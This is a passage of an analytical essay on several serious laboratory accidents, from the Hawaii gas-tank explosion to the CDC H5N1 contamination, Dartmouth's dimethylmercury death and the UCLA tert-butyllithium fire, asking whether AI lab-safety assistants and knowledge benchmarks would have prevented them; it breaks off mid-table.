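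The two explanations call for different advice. If the gauge sparked, an intrinsically safe gauge would probably have prevented the explosion. If static was the cause, such a gauge would have made little difference, and Merlic and colleagues conclude that the missing safety rating was not a factor. "Use an intrinsically safe gauge" is a standard and correct answer, but following it might still have left Ekins-Coward with an explosive tank. Keeping the gases separate until they reached the bioreactor would have prevented this explosion under either explanation. The laboratory's other postdoctoral researcher was running a bioreactor that way in the same room.

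### Would an assistant have helped?

#### What the laboratory knew

The three researchers in the laboratory knew that mixtures of hydrogen and oxygen were hazardous. In *Thea Ekins-Coward receives $6.7 million dollar settlement from University of Hawaii-Manoa*, Chemjobber (2025) suggested that researchers often lack the training to control static. Some commenters objected that anyone who had passed high-school chemistry should recognise a tank of such a mixture as a bomb. Chemjobber replied that the gas was obviously dangerous, but that most chemists don't learn to check whether their equipment could produce sparks.

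Ekins-Coward knew enough to ask about explosive limits, but may not have known how little energy could ignite the gas or that paint could insulate a tank. AIChE's *Process safety in the laboratory* (2016), a safety bulletin for manufacturing staff, calls the failure to recognise the hazard in the tank more fundamental than the static discharge. So missing knowledge seems to have mattered more here than at Texas Tech, and a model with good textbook knowledge could have supplied much of it.

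#### What she asked

Ekins-Coward raised the subject herself, which makes this accident an unusually strong case for an assistant that answers questions. In the earlier invented example, researchers consulted the assistant in one dangerous situation in ten, and it prevented 4.5% of accidents. If they always consulted it and the other numbers stayed the same, it would prevent 45%.

Her notes also asked whether she needed a flameproof lab coat and whether all the gases should be at the same pressure. An assistant could have answered every point correctly without showing which one was most important. It might have recommended the flameproof coat, which would have been sensible for a small fire, but Merlic and colleagues concluded that no protective equipment could have prevented her worst injuries in the explosion.

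The assistant should first have explained that a gas mixture within its explosive limits is explosive in any quantity, and that a larger quantity does more damage. It should then have told her to keep the oxygen separate until it reached the bioreactor, as she had suggested and as Yu's original plan required.

#### What the assistant could have seen

A correct answer on 21 October might not have been enough, because the team may not yet have decided to use one tank. In that case, an assistant that was given no further information would have advised on a plan the team later changed.

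With access to the laboratory's records, it could have caught the change. The laboratory ordered the tank 16 days after Ekins-Coward sent her questions, and her notebooks, unlike the patchy ones at Texas Tech, recorded the pressure and composition of the fillings. A camera would have helped less because the tank had no label showing its contents. Software that blocks unsafe movements could have stopped a robot from adding oxygen to a tank of hydrogen, but a person filled this tank by hand.

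#### Whether Yu would have agreed

Ekins-Coward couldn't have acted on the answer by herself, since she and Yu planned the experiments together. Afterwards, each told the fire department that the other had designed the tank. But she was new to the laboratory, while Yu had worked with these bacteria since 2008 and had trained her to mix the gases.

In the formula, the chance that people heed a warning then becomes the chance that she takes it to Yu multiplied by the chance that he agrees. With invented values of 90% and 40% for these, the assistant would avert about 32% of such accidents instead of 45%.

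Yu might have listened. Before hiring her, he asked about her safety responsibilities in earlier laboratories, which Merlic and colleagues praise as good and uncommon practice. He also acted on the ignition, though too narrowly. In October, the laboratory hadn't yet bought the tank, so changing the plan would have been easy.

On the other hand, Yu reportedly dismissed the shocks, and the laboratory had used the small vessel for months without an accident. Paul Bracher, a chemist at Saint Louis University who wasn't involved in the investigation, told Chemistry World that Yu was negligent, but also that PIs have too much to do. A busy PI might easily have read a chatbot's warning as generic caution. The warning would have been harder to dismiss if it had included a comparison of his mixture with the published limit and an alternative that would also save gas.

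An outside opinion might have worked better. Merlic and colleagues think the accident would have been unlikely if other members of the institute had reviewed the experiment. They can't prove this, but it fits the technician's reaction. The assistant could have helped Ekins-Coward write a one-page description of the tank for a colleague or the safety office. The safety office alone might not have been enough, since only two of its staff directly supported research in more than 500 laboratory rooms.

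#### The day before the explosion

The second good opportunity came on 15 March. If Ekins-Coward had told an assistant about the cracking sound and said she had agreed to stop using the vessel, the assistant would have needed to ask what else in the laboratory held the same gases or had the same kind of gauge. Only helping her find out what was wrong with the vessel would have repeated Yu's mistake.

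Her answer would have created an immediate problem, because the tank had been in use since the day before and probably still held explosive gas. Telling her to empty it could have been dangerous. In 1988, a cylinder of a different explosive mixture travelled more than 3,000 miles across the United States without igniting, then exploded when someone opened the valve to dispose of the gas, killing three people. The safer advice would have been to leave the tank alone, keep everyone out of the room and call the fire department.

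## The CDC influenza laboratory, 2014: experienced staff in a hurry

Missing knowledge contributed to the trouble in Hawaii but explains much less of what happened at the CDC's influenza laboratory in Atlanta on 17 January 2014. An experienced scientist, rushing to a meeting, worked with a mild bird flu virus (H9N2) and a dangerous one (H5N1) on the same morning. Some H5N1 got into the H9N2 culture, most likely during that work. The CDC later sent the culture to a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) laboratory, where it killed chickens.

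As far as anyone knows, no person was exposed. Both laboratories had the containment that H5N1 requires, so for people this was a near miss. The fullest account is the CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014). The report comes from an internal investigation, but the CDC (2014) acknowledged in a press statement that USDA inspectors reached many of the same findings.

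### 51 minutes for a 90-minute job

The scientist described working with H9N2, then cleaning the work cabinet, then working with two strains of H5N1. Each stage takes about 30 minutes, so the job takes at least 90 minutes, plus time to set up and to shower afterwards.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:13 | The scientist enters the high-containment suite |
| 10:50 and 10:54 | The scientist opens the freezer that holds the viruses |
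| 11:45 | The scientist signs out |
| 12:00 | The meeting begins |

Card readers recorded the entry and the freezer openings, and the scientist signed out by hand. Only 51 minutes passed between the second freezer opening and the exit, including the shower and a change of clothes. The scientist admitted being in a rush.

These times show that the scientist cut something short, but not what. Even without the 30 minutes of cleaning, the work would have taken 60 minutes, not 51. The order the scientist described can't explain the contamination either, because the scientist would have finished with H9N2 before taking out H5N1. The CDC suggests that the scientist may have had both viruses in the cabinet at once, or handled H5N1 first and not cleaned properly afterwards. Nobody can check, because the scientist kept no notes of this work and couldn't remember the details almost six months later.

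A WHO vaccine consultation scheduled for February added to the pressure from the meeting. The CDC's Influenza Division usually supplies 50–75% of the data for these consultations. Everyone the investigators interviewed from the division described competing demands.

The investigators did not find that anyone was fatigued. A heavy workload can cause fatigue, but time pressure is a separate problem. A well-rested person may still skip a step to reach a noon meeting, and moving the meeting would help that person more than a day off.

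The rush may not have been unusual, though. The CDC's report gives no times for other mornings. If the scientist usually took about 50 minutes, procedural drift would be a better explanation than one badly timed meeting. The investigators recommended testing everything the scientist had prepared in the previous year, so they apparently didn't assume this was a single lapse.

### More than 500 documents, but not the one they needed

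The scientist's branch had more than 500 documents in its quality system, but no approved SOP for keeping flu strains apart when this team handled several on the same day. Another CDC flu laboratory had undated guidelines on this. The investigators also found that two teams had different SOPs for the same kind of culture work, and only one of the SOPs called for a control sample without virus.

No SOP required the team to test a culture for other strains before sending it out. The team confirmed that H9N2 was present but did not rule out H5N1. Later work at the CDC did not reveal the contamination either. Two ferrets that received virus from the first culture stayed healthy, and their antibodies matched H9N2. That culture contained very little H5N1, but the H5N1 signal was 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger in the second culture, which the team had grown from the first and sent to the USDA.

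A test before shipment would probably have been the best safeguard, because it would have worked no matter what went wrong in January. The team had almost eight weeks to run one.

### From January to July

| Date in 2014 | Event | Days since the probable contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | H5N1 probably gets into the H9N2 culture | 0 |
| 12 March | The CDC ships the culture to the USDA | 54 |
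| 23 May | The USDA tells the CDC team leader about the H5N1, and the team confirms it | 126 |
| 23 June | The team leader tells the branch chief | 157 |
| 2 July | The team leader tells the director of the Influenza Division | 166 |
| 9 July | The division makes an official report, and CDC leaders find out | 173 |

People at the CDC first learned of the contamination after 126 days, but the agency's leaders didn't know about it for another 47.

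A second CDC team had been working with the contaminated virus since February, and nobody had warned it. When that team got strange results, its leader suspected a mistake in the team's own work. The first team's leader told the branch chief about the contamination only after a question from the second team. By then the CDC had announced that another of its laboratories might have exposed workers to live anthrax, according to *CDC probe of H5N1 cross-contamination reveals protocol lapses, reporting delays*, by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

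In May, the team leader first worried about having wasted a USDA colleague's resources. The leader then considered the rules for "select agents", dangerous germs and toxins that the US government regulates closely, and decided that no report was necessary. Laboratories had to report a release, and H5N1 had never left suitable containment.

This reasoning was wrong but understandable. Official guidance didn't describe an unauthorised transfer as a release. The division had finished its reporting flow chart 16 days before the USDA's call, and the chart covered only possible exposures, injuries and illnesses. But sending H5N1 to another laboratory requires advance approval, which nobody had obtained because nobody knew the shipment contained it. The CDC concluded that sound judgement should have led the team leader to tell a supervisor immediately, whatever the guidance said. That seems right,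 since the second team needed to know what it was handling.

The delay continued higher up, where the division's director first wanted more information and then waited until everyone concerned could meet. According to *CDC director kept in the dark*, Tom Frieden, who led the CDC, called the incident the most distressing of several that year, partly because he had learned of it less than 48 hours earlier. The Western Producer's *Sloppy science blamed for U.S. bird flu scare* reports that Richard Ebright, a biologist at Rutgers University, wanted a civil or criminal investigation. The CDC's investigators thought the team leader's delay was not deliberate.

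### The Ebola tubes in December

The CDC had another mix-up that December, this time in a laboratory with the highest level of containment. The CDC's *Report on the Potential Exposure to Ebola Virus* (2015) describes a study in which staff took two swabs from each animal every day. They put one swab in liquid that inactivates the virus, so that it could be tested in a lower-containment laboratory. They put the other in a tube meant to preserve live virus, which had to stay in the high-containment laboratory.

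Both liquids were clear and the tubes were the same size and brand. Only the live-virus tubes had printed labels and blue caps, but the caps were off because the swabs were sticking out. On 22 December, one technician left the wrong set for a second technician, who didn't notice the labels and sent the samples out. A scientist then checked the volume and the seal, and both were fine.

All three staff members had 5 to 10 years of experience at this level of containment and had done the same work for two weeks without trouble. The CDC mainly blames a workflow that made the tubes easy to confuse and the lack of a full written study plan. It does not mention haste or fatigue. Laboratory staff hadn't yet fully adopted a new certificate that both the sender and the recipient of such samples had to sign.

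The response was much faster than in May. The scientist noticed the mistake the next day and immediately had the other laboratory cleared. Staff reported it within an hour, according to CIDRAP's *CDC lab tech still healthy after possible Ebola exposure*. The public learned of it on 24 December from the CDC's *Lab Safety Report on Ebola Virus Transfer* (2014). The technician who had handled the samples never became ill, and later tests suggested that the samples probably contained no live virus.

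Better training after the H5N1 incident may have helped, but this case was also easier to recognise because someone might have been exposed to Ebola.

### What a knowledge test would have shown

The H5N1 scientist and the team leader were both experienced researchers. The scientist described the right way to keep the strains apart, but only after the accident, so the description isn't perfect evidence of what they knew in January. Still, a *LabSafety Bench*-style question about cleaning a cabinet between two viruses would almost certainly have been easy for them.

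The staff knew the procedure, so they would have had little reason to ask an assistant about it. If nobody asks, the chance of a right answer does not affect the result of the earlier formula, so an assistant with a perfect exam score would have been no more useful that morning than one with a poor score.

Knowledge mattered more in May. The scientist and the team leader had both completed online training that tested them on when to report an incident, but none of its scenarios resembled this one. The training may have taught them to recognise standard cases without preparing them for a shipment that broke the rules by accident.

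The team leader might well have asked an AI assistant whether to report the contamination. An assistant that looked up only the definition of a release could have confirmed the wrong conclusion. A better one would also have checked the rules on transfers and advised the team leader to tell a supervisor and warn anyone else who had the culture. A written test could cover this quite well by describing the shipment and asking what to do next, without using the word "report".

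### Detecting a skipped step

To notice the problem in January, an assistant would have needed information about the work itself:

| Source | What it would have revealed | What would have stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and exit times | 92 minutes in the suite | That 37 of them passed before the scientist opened the freezer |
| Freezer and exit times | At most 55 minutes for a 90-minute job | Which step the scientist cut short |
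| Calendar | A meeting at noon | Whether the scientist would rush |
| Video | The order of work and the cleaning | Contamination too small to see |
| Completed checklist | What the scientist reported doing | Steps ticked but not done |

Software that compared only the entry and exit times with the 90-minute minimum would not have flagged a problem. The freezer records reveal the shortfall, and ordinary software could calculate it from them if it knew how long the job should take. This team had no SOP that gave that figure, so the investigators worked it out from the scientist's own description. An assistant could have asked for the same description before the work began.

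Video could provide more detail. *LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) describes smart glasses that send short clips to a model, which compares them with a written protocol. The team tested models on recordings with labelled errors such as lapses in sterile technique, mismatched steps and wrong timing. General models available in 2025 scored about 2 out of 5 at finding the errors, while a specially trained model exceeded 90% accuracy. This is promising, but the team held back only about a tenth of its recordings for testing, which probably means 20 to 25 sessions by some of the same seven researchers who appear in the training videos.

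A skipped step is hard to spot because the current image may look normal, so a model needs a record of earlier steps. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a headset assistant that keeps such a record. In a Harvard cleanroom, it tracked the current step with 51% higher accuracy than general models. Results on *LabOPBench* also suggest that models have difficulty using earlier steps to interpret what they see now. The eight models tested did worst on processing after a reaction, which often required this, averaging 34.9%. The questions are hard for people too, with PhD participants averaging 45.9% on a 100-question subset where the best model scored 43.7%.

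Much of the evidence for wearable assistants comes from novices. Junior scientists with a week of *LabOS* training produced results that Cong couldn't distinguish from an expert's, according to Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts*. The CDC scientist was already an expert, so showing them the next step would probably have added little. They needed a system that could detect when they had skipped a step.

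Like written exams, tests of skipped steps can give the answer away. *EgoErrorVQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models written instructions and first-person videos of everyday tasks such as cooking and putting up a tent. People averaged 3.77 out of 5 and GPT-4o averaged 3.17. The team rejected the question "Is there anything wrong in this video?" as too general for a meaningful evaluation and asked about particular steps instead. That makes scoring more reliable, but a question about whether someone added the coriander identifies the step to check.

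A text-only test can check for a missing protocol step. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced four kinds of defect into protocols and collected real errors from entrants in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. Its system corrected the errors better than leading general models. Such a system could have helped the CDC team write its missing SOP, but it could not have shown whether anyone followed the procedure.

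A written test could also check whether a model uses records. The model would receive the CDC's times, a description of the 90-minute job and a request to fill in the shipping form. It would pass if it pointed out that the times didn't fit and suggested testing the culture for H5N1 first. This would test the model's reasoning, but not whether a real laboratory would give it the records. The records also have to exist. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, argues that systems must preserve times as the work happens, not reconstruct them later. When the CDC held its interviews, the scientist could no longer remember the morning, but the card-reader times were still available.

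### A warning at 10:50

Scientists may welcome this kind of help. Some of those interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) imagined AI that would keep track of several tasks around the laboratory, for example by alerting them to an incubator door left open in another room. Such an alert helps someone who has forgotten a step more than someone who is cutting it short on purpose, and nobody knows which happened at the CDC.

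The timing of the warning would also have mattered. The scientist first opened the freezer at 10:50, so a 90-minute job could not have finished before 12:20, even without the shower. An assistant could have pointed this out then and suggested leaving H5N1 for another day. Postponing would have been inconvenient with the February deadline approaching, but much easier than stopping halfway through. By 11:45 it was too late to prevent the contamination, and the useful advice would have been to keep the culture in the freezer until someone had tested it. The scientist could have followed that advice and still got to the meeting on time.

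## Dartmouth, 1996, and UCLA, 2008: how far missing knowledge explains an accident

The CDC scientist knew how to keep two viruses apart but was short of time. Two older accidents, both fatal, are much better reasons to test knowledge. Karen Wetterhahn, a chemistry professor at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, wore gloves that gave almost no protection against the mercury compound she was handling. Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research associate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), transferred a dangerous liquid in a way its supplier advised against.

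### A few drops on a glove

On 14 August 1996, Wetterhahn was preparing a mercury standard, a reference sample for calibrating a laboratory instrument. While working in a fume hood with dimethylmercury, a colourless liquid, she spilled one to several drops on the back of her gloved left hand. She took off the disposable latex gloves promptly and thought no more about it, according to OSHA's safety bulletin *Dimethylmercury* (1998).

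Five months later, her balance and speech began to fail. *Delayed cerebellar disease and death after accidental exposure to dimethylmercury* (Nierenberg, 1998) reports that her blood contained 4,000 micrograms of mercury per litre (the normal range is 1 to 8). On day 168 after the spill, doctors started drug treatment to remove the mercury, but eight days later she stopped responding to sight, sound or light touch. She died on 8 June 1997.

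The case report works backwards from her blood to the dose:

- 4,000 micrograms per litre × 4.2 litres of blood = 16.8 mg of mercury in her blood
- 16.8 mg ÷ 0.05 = 336 mg in her whole body, since only about 5% stays in the blood
- 336 mg × 4 = 1,344 mg originally, since the body halves the amount about every 75 days

That is more than three times the lethal dose of roughly 400 mg, and it corresponds to about 0.44 millilitres of liquid. In *Handling dimethylmercury*, Blayney, Winn and Nierenberg (1997) estimated that she had spilled 0.1 to 0.5 millilitres. She must therefore have absorbed most of a spill near the top of that range, or breathed in some of the vapour as well. Inhalation was highly unlikely according to the 1997 letter, but possible according to the case report a year later.

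### What people knew about gloves in 1996

After the diagnosis, an independent laboratory tested gloves of the same type. Dimethylmercury went through disposable latex in 15 seconds or less, but none got through a plastic laminate glove in four hours.

Dimethylmercury was already known to be toxic. Two laboratory assistants had died in 1865 after helping to make it for the first time, and another laboratory worker died about a century later. How much people knew about gloves is harder to establish. Chemistry World's *Looking back at how the death of Karen Wetterhahn changed lab safety* gives the usual account, that Wetterhahn followed the safety rules for the compound.

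Some safety professionals disagree. In the email discussion *OSHA materials on Karen Wetterhahn's mercury exposure*, Rossol (2022) recalls training workers in the 1990s to use standard permeation tests, which measure how fast a chemical passes through a glove. Glove makers supplied the results, because the safety data sheets for chemicals seldom named a glove. Wright (2022), in the same discussion, remembers hearing that the data sheet Wetterhahn consulted had recommended latex, but couldn't find a copy from the time. The case report quotes a data sheet that called only for "appropriate" chemical-resistant gloves, which fits Rossol's account better.

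OSHA fined Dartmouth for not training staff properly on the limits of disposable gloves, according to Mental Floss.

The accident involved two missing facts. The first was whether latex keeps out dimethylmercury, and there is no sign that anyone had published a test of this before 1997. Specialists already knew the second, that thin disposable gloves were a poor barrier to many chemicals and that anyone using a highly toxic one should look up permeation data. Wetterhahn was an expert on the toxicity of metals, which is a different subject. OSHA's bulletin advises employers more generally not to assume that eminent researchers have adequate safety information.

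### The fire at UCLA

Sangji joined Patrick Harran's laboratory on 13 October 2008, five months after finishing her bachelor's degree. Four days later she ran a reaction that used tert-butyllithium, a liquid that ignites on contact with air. On 29 December she set out to repeat it at three times the scale. She needed 159.5 millilitres of the liquid and was drawing up about 53 millilitres at a time when the plunger came out of the syringe. The liquid caught fire on her hands and torso. She was wearing a synthetic sweatshirt and no lab coat. She died 18 days later from burns to about 43% of her body.

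The most detailed account comes from Baudendistel (2009), in *Investigation Report*, written for Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency. Baudendistel was building a criminal case, so the conclusions are harsher than the evidence sometimes requires, but the report includes long extracts from interviews. Kemsley (2009), in *Learning From UCLA*, reconstructed the experiment from Sangji's notebook and official records. Together they show how far her method was from the supplier's advice:

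| | Supplier's advice | What Sangji did |
|---|---|---|
| Needle | 1 to 2 feet long, so that the bottle can stay upright | Used one about 2 inches long, so she had to tip the bottle |
| Bottle | Clamp it | Apparently left it loose |
| Plunger | Let nitrogen pressure push it back | Pulled it by hand |
| Syringe | Dry glass, with at least twice the volume needed | Used 60 ml plastic for about 53 ml |
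| Several transfers | Use a fresh syringe each time | Apparently reused the same one |
| More than 50 ml | Use a double-ended needle instead of a syringe | Used a syringe |

Nobody knows which of these differences mattered most. Sangji told fire investigators that she had pulled the plunger out too far, which is easy to do when a 60-millilitre syringe already holds 53. Kemsley lists other possibilities, including a jammed syringe and a nitrogen supply she had forgotten to turn on. Sangji also said that hexane, a flammable solvent, had spilled on her clothes. Kemsley reports an open flask of it in the hood, but Baudendistel writes that there was none nearby.

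Tripling the batch made the double-ended needle the obvious choice. In October, Sangji had needed about 54 millilitres, which just fits in one 60-millilitre syringe. In December, filling the syringe only halfway would have meant six transfers. Stanford's rule, which limits each increase in a reaction to threefold, would have allowed this step with the PI's approval. Harran knew that she planned a larger batch but said he didn't know how much larger. He considered the scale appropriate, although he would have preferred the double-ended needle.

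#### Where she learned the method

Before the October reaction, Sangji emailed Paul Hurley, an experienced postdoctoral researcher, to ask for the procedure. Hurley thought he had probably given her a printed copy, but couldn't remember what he had told her. His habits were much like hers. He pulled the plunger by hand, didn't usually clamp the bottle and filled syringes nearly to the top. He had learned these habits from other researchers and had probably never read the supplier's bulletin properly.

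Hurley had also had near misses. The plunger stuck in about one transfer in 20, and when it did, he pulled a little harder. A few times he had pulled the plunger all the way out, though most likely never with a liquid that ignites in air. At his rate, the chance of a stuck plunger would be 5% for one transfer and about 14% for three. Reusing a syringe would probably raise the chance.

By late December, Hurley had left UCLA. The only other person in the room with Sangji had never used tert-butyllithium. A postdoctoral researcher next door, Hui Ding, knew that the syringe should hold twice the volume being transferred, but wasn't working with her. Harran was in his office on the floor above.

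#### What Harran and the university replied

Harran first told investigators that his laboratory followed the supplier's bulletin and that Sangji had done the reaction successfully about three times. Her notebook shows she had done it once. He later said that the bulletin was only a general guide, and that he had not discussed the dangers of tert-butyllithium with her or checked what Hurley had taught her. He had watched her transfer a less dangerous chemical on her first day, and he argued the technique was essentially the same.

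This argument has some merit, since both transfers have to keep air out. But a mistake with the less dangerous chemical would not have set her on fire, so her success with it was weak evidence that she was ready for tert-butyllithium.

Harran and UCLA both described Sangji as an experienced chemist, and a university spokesperson told Kemsley that her work history showed she was familiar with chemicals that ignite in air. But her undergraduate adviser and her previous employer both said she had not worked with such chemicals. The employer, a drug company, had allowed her to do experiments only under close supervision.

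#### Lab coats

A university inspector had noted on 30 October that people in Harran's laboratory weren't wearing lab coats. Harran asked to postpone the follow-up meeting until the group moved to new rooms, and the inspector agreed. Harran said he encouraged people to wear coats and had always seen Sangji in one, but several colleagues said she often went without. UCLA's safety staff knew that working without a coat was common across the university, and they treated the rule requiring coats as a recommendation.

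An ordinary lab coat might not have protected Sangji. When a colleague wrapped his around her to smother the flames, it caught fire. The supplier's staff wear fire-resistant coats for this work.

UCLA had given her no general safety training either. Its two-hour class for graduate students covered protective equipment, storage and spills, so it might have persuaded her to wear a lab coat, but it probably wouldn't have changed how she used the syringe. The CSB reached a similar conclusion about general training at Texas Tech.

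#### The legal outcome

Cal/OSHA fined the university $31,875. By then, UCLA had bought flame-resistant coats and updated its procedures for dangerous chemicals, according to the Daily Bruin (2009). Prosecutors later brought criminal charges against Harran and the Regents, the university's governing board. University officials called the charges "outrageous" and pointed out that Cal/OSHA's first investigation had found no wilful violations, according to Claims Journal (2012).

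The Regents agreed to new safety measures and a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name, and prosecutors then dropped the case against them, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. Harran reached a separate agreement in 2014 without pleading guilty, and a judge dismissed his case in 2018.

### Who knew what

When missing knowledge causes an accident, either nobody knew the relevant fact, or others in the field knew it but the worker didn't. In the first case, someone has to do an experiment to discover it. In the second, a well-informed assistant can help. In other accidents, the worker knew the fact but didn't act on it, and reminding them of it usually adds little.

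Most accidents involve several facts, so it makes more sense to sort the facts than the accidents:

| Accident | Nobody knew | The field knew, but the worker apparently didn't | The worker knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth | How fast dimethylmercury goes through latex | Glove choice needs permeation data | The compound is toxic |
| UCLA | – | How to transfer a large volume safely | The liquid ignites in air |
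| Texas Tech | How 5 grams of a new compound would behave when wet | Tests on small samples don't show that a large batch is safe | The compound can explode |
| Hawaii | – | How little energy can ignite the gas, and that the tank needed grounding | Hydrogen and oxygen can explode |
| CDC | – | When to report a shipment that broke the rules by accident | How to keep two viruses apart |

The last column lists the basic hazard or precaution in each case, which a simple exam question would cover. Sangji told the fire investigators that tert-butyllithium ignites in air, and the bottle's label had the same warning. She would have answered a question on that correctly. A question about needle length or syringe size would have been much more useful.

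The middle column is the best argument for knowledge benchmarks. It has an entry for every accident, although the CDC entry concerns what happened after the contamination. A model that reliably stated these facts could have given people information they needed.

### Would an assistant have helped?

Sangji's accident fits the four questions better than any of the others. Harran, Ding and another student each knew part of the right method, but she hadn't learned it from them. She asked for help, and the person she asked had bad habits. If she had asked an AI assistant instead, its knowledge would have mattered a great deal. As an invented example, suppose she had an 80% chance of following its advice. Raising its chance of a right answer from 50% to 90% would then raise the chance of preventing the accident from 40% to 72%. The same improvement would not have helped at the CDC that January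 morning, because nobody there had a reason to ask.

However, Sangji asked for a procedure, not for advice about syringes. Her notebook recorded volumes, temperatures and times in detail, and an assistant could have supplied these correctly without mentioning the needle. In December she might have asked only for the new quantities, or calculated them herself. A good assistant would have noticed that 159.5 millilitres was too much for the syringe method and asked how she planned to transfer it.

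She would probably have taken advice to use a longer needle if the laboratory had one. Advice to wear a lab coat would have been harder to follow when people around her ignored the same advice from an inspector.

Wetterhahn might not have asked about gloves, since she apparently thought hers were adequate. An assistant that read her plan could have raised the issue unprompted, and changing gloves would have been easy. Stuart, a safety officer, recalls that she chose latex because it made fine work easier, but if warned, she could at least have weighed that against the risk.

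The assistant would have had another chance to help after the spill. OSHA now advises anyone who may have touched dimethylmercury to report it and seek medical attention as soon as possible. Wetterhahn had no symptoms for about three months, so she had no obvious reason to do either. Early treatment might not have saved her, but experiments in mice suggest that the drug she received works best when given within a few days of exposure.

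### Answer keys go out of date

An AI assistant in 1996 could have given Wetterhahn only the advice available then. A safety benchmark built that year from official guidance, as LabSafety Bench later was, might have included a question about gloves for dimethylmercury. If Wright's recollection is right, the answer in the key would have been latex. If the key came from the data sheet in the case report, the answer would have been "appropriate chemical-resistant gloves". A model could have earned full marks by repeating whichever answer was in the key, and Wetterhahn could still have worn the same gloves. A model that warned against latex could have lost marks.

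The advice has changed more than once since then:

| Date | Advice on gloves for dimethylmercury |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | "Appropriate" chemical-resistant gloves |
| May 1997, Blayney and colleagues | Laminate gloves under heavy-duty gloves of neoprene, nitrile or similar |
| March 1998, OSHA | Laminate gloves under tear-resistant ones, with a warning that neoprene is unsuitable for direct contact |
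| 2019, Harvard | Laminate gloves under thick nitrile ones, and no neoprene |

The last row comes from Harvard University (2019). A model that recommended wearing neoprene gloves over laminate ones would have matched the 1997 advice but could lose marks on a test built from Harvard's. The laminate provides most of the protection in both versions, so this difference matters much less than the original mistake. Still, a benchmark needs dates on its sources and someone to review the answers when the guidance changes.

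A test written today would use the corrected glove advice as its answer, so it would catch a model that still recommended latex. But Wetterhahn's death is now one of the best-known accidents in chemistry, and a model can answer correctly by recalling it. The score wouldn't show whether the model would raise doubts about the recommended gloves for a less famous chemical.

Guidance can also be incomplete or disputed. The supplier's bulletin on tert-butyllithium limits syringes to 50 millilitres in one passage and 100 in another. Mark Potyen, a scientist at the supplier, told Baudendistel that the bulletin doesn't expressly forbid plastic syringes, though its instructions on drying effectively rule them out. Harran and Ding disliked pressurising the bottle, as the bulletin recommends, because they thought that could be dangerous too. A multiple-choice question with one correct answer would not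 show this disagreement.

Newer guidance leaves more for the laboratory to work out. The University of Kentucky's *Lithiation Reaction Lab Reaction Safety Summary* (2026) explains the hazards of tert-butyllithium and similar chemicals, then helps researchers write an SOP for their own reaction. A benchmark could use such a document as a source for the hazards, but not for the finished SOP.

### Materials that nobody has tested

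Research laboratories regularly make compounds that no glove maker has tested. The best answer to "Which gloves should I wear?" may then be that nobody knows. A model trained on existing texts can easily fail to give that answer, because similar compounds have plausible answers. It might recommend a glove that works for one of them, with no indication that the recommendation is a guess.

An assistant can give good advice even without the crucial fact. In 1996, it couldn't have known the 15-second result, but it could have known that a tiny amount of dimethylmercury could kill. That was reason enough to ask whether the work needed dimethylmercury. OSHA later reported that less dangerous mercury salts could replace it for most calibrations. Using one of those instead would have protected Wetterhahn whatever her gloves were made of. If she had needed dimethylmercury, the assistant could have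 suggested testing the gloves first.

A benchmark could test this with unpublished glove measurements, much as *onepot-Bench 0* uses unpublished reactions. The model would receive a compound's properties and the usual data sheet information. It would get credit for pointing out that permeation data are missing, suggesting a safer substitute and explaining how to test the glove. Other questions would use chemicals with good published data, so a model couldn't score well by claiming ignorance every time.

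A benchmark should also include requests about new processes, both where guidance exists and where it doesn't. Sangji's December reaction used the same chemistry as the October one, and the supplier had already published advice on larger transfers. At Texas Tech, nobody had data on 5 grams of the new compound. A student in the first situation needs the existing instructions, while a student in the second needs to stop until someone has evidence.

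## What larger collections of accidents show about fatigue, supervision and procedure

Four of the five accidents killed or maimed someone, and the fifth sent a dangerous virus to another laboratory. Accidents that serious attract investigators, so their causes may not be typical. Larger collections of accidents confirm that people often handle materials or equipment wrongly, which is usually an immediate cause. They contain much less about underlying causes and almost nothing about fatigue or working alone.

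### Everyday injuries

Most laboratory injuries are very different from the five accidents. *Analysis of injury data to improve safety and training* (Simmons, Matos and Simpson, 2017) covers 1,497 laboratory injuries that Iowa State University employees reported between 2001 and 2014. From 2007, when the descriptions became detailed enough to classify properly, animals caused 26.1% of the injuries, cuts and punctures accounted for 23.3%, and chemicals caused only 9.2%. To prevent most injuries at Iowa State, an AI assistant would need to know a lot about hazards such as cat bites and cracked glassware, though one meant to prevent deaths would need to concentrate on rarer events.

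The Iowa State data are also unusual in including a rate, about 1.24 laboratory injuries per 100 full-time employees each year. With 107 injuries a year, that rate implies about 8,600 employees, who must include many people who never enter a laboratory. The rate for laboratory workers is therefore higher, but nobody can calculate it from these figures.

Simmons and colleagues recorded who got hurt and how, but left out the underlying causes to avoid a bias among investigators. Earlier research had found that investigators tend to assume the employee did something unsafe.

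### What the accident studies counted

Gopalaswami and Han (2020), in *Analysis of laboratory incident database*, collected 128 incidents from 2012 to 2015 by setting up email alerts for news stories. About a third happened in secondary schools. They gave each incident one direct cause, which is close to what this subject usually calls an immediate cause:

| Direct cause | Share of 128 incidents |
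|---|---|
| Improper storage or handling | 40% |
| Equipment failure | 14% |
| Runaway reaction | 12% |
| Lack of training or of a suitable procedure | 6% |
| Deliberate breach of a known procedure | 3% |
| Missing protective equipment | 2% |

The remaining 23% or so presumably had no known cause. "Improper storage or handling" covers everything from dropping a beaker to using a cracked pipe, so it doesn't explain why an accident happened. One explosion burned an 18-year-old pupil's hands and face. The database lists the chemical as unknown but still gives improper storage or handling as the cause.

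Several Chinese studies try to go deeper with the "24Model", which has two levels (the organisation and the individual) and four stages. A poor safety culture leads to weak management systems, which lead to bad habits, which lead to the unsafe act or condition that sets off the accident. Gao, Xu and Hu (2025), in *Analysis and Countermeasures of University Laboratory Safety Accidents Based on "2-4" Model*, applied it to 42 university accidents from 2015 to 2024. They found unsafe acts in 26 accidents and unsafe conditions in 21, with some accidents in both groups. Explosions and fires differed greatly:

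| | 18 explosions | 22 fires |
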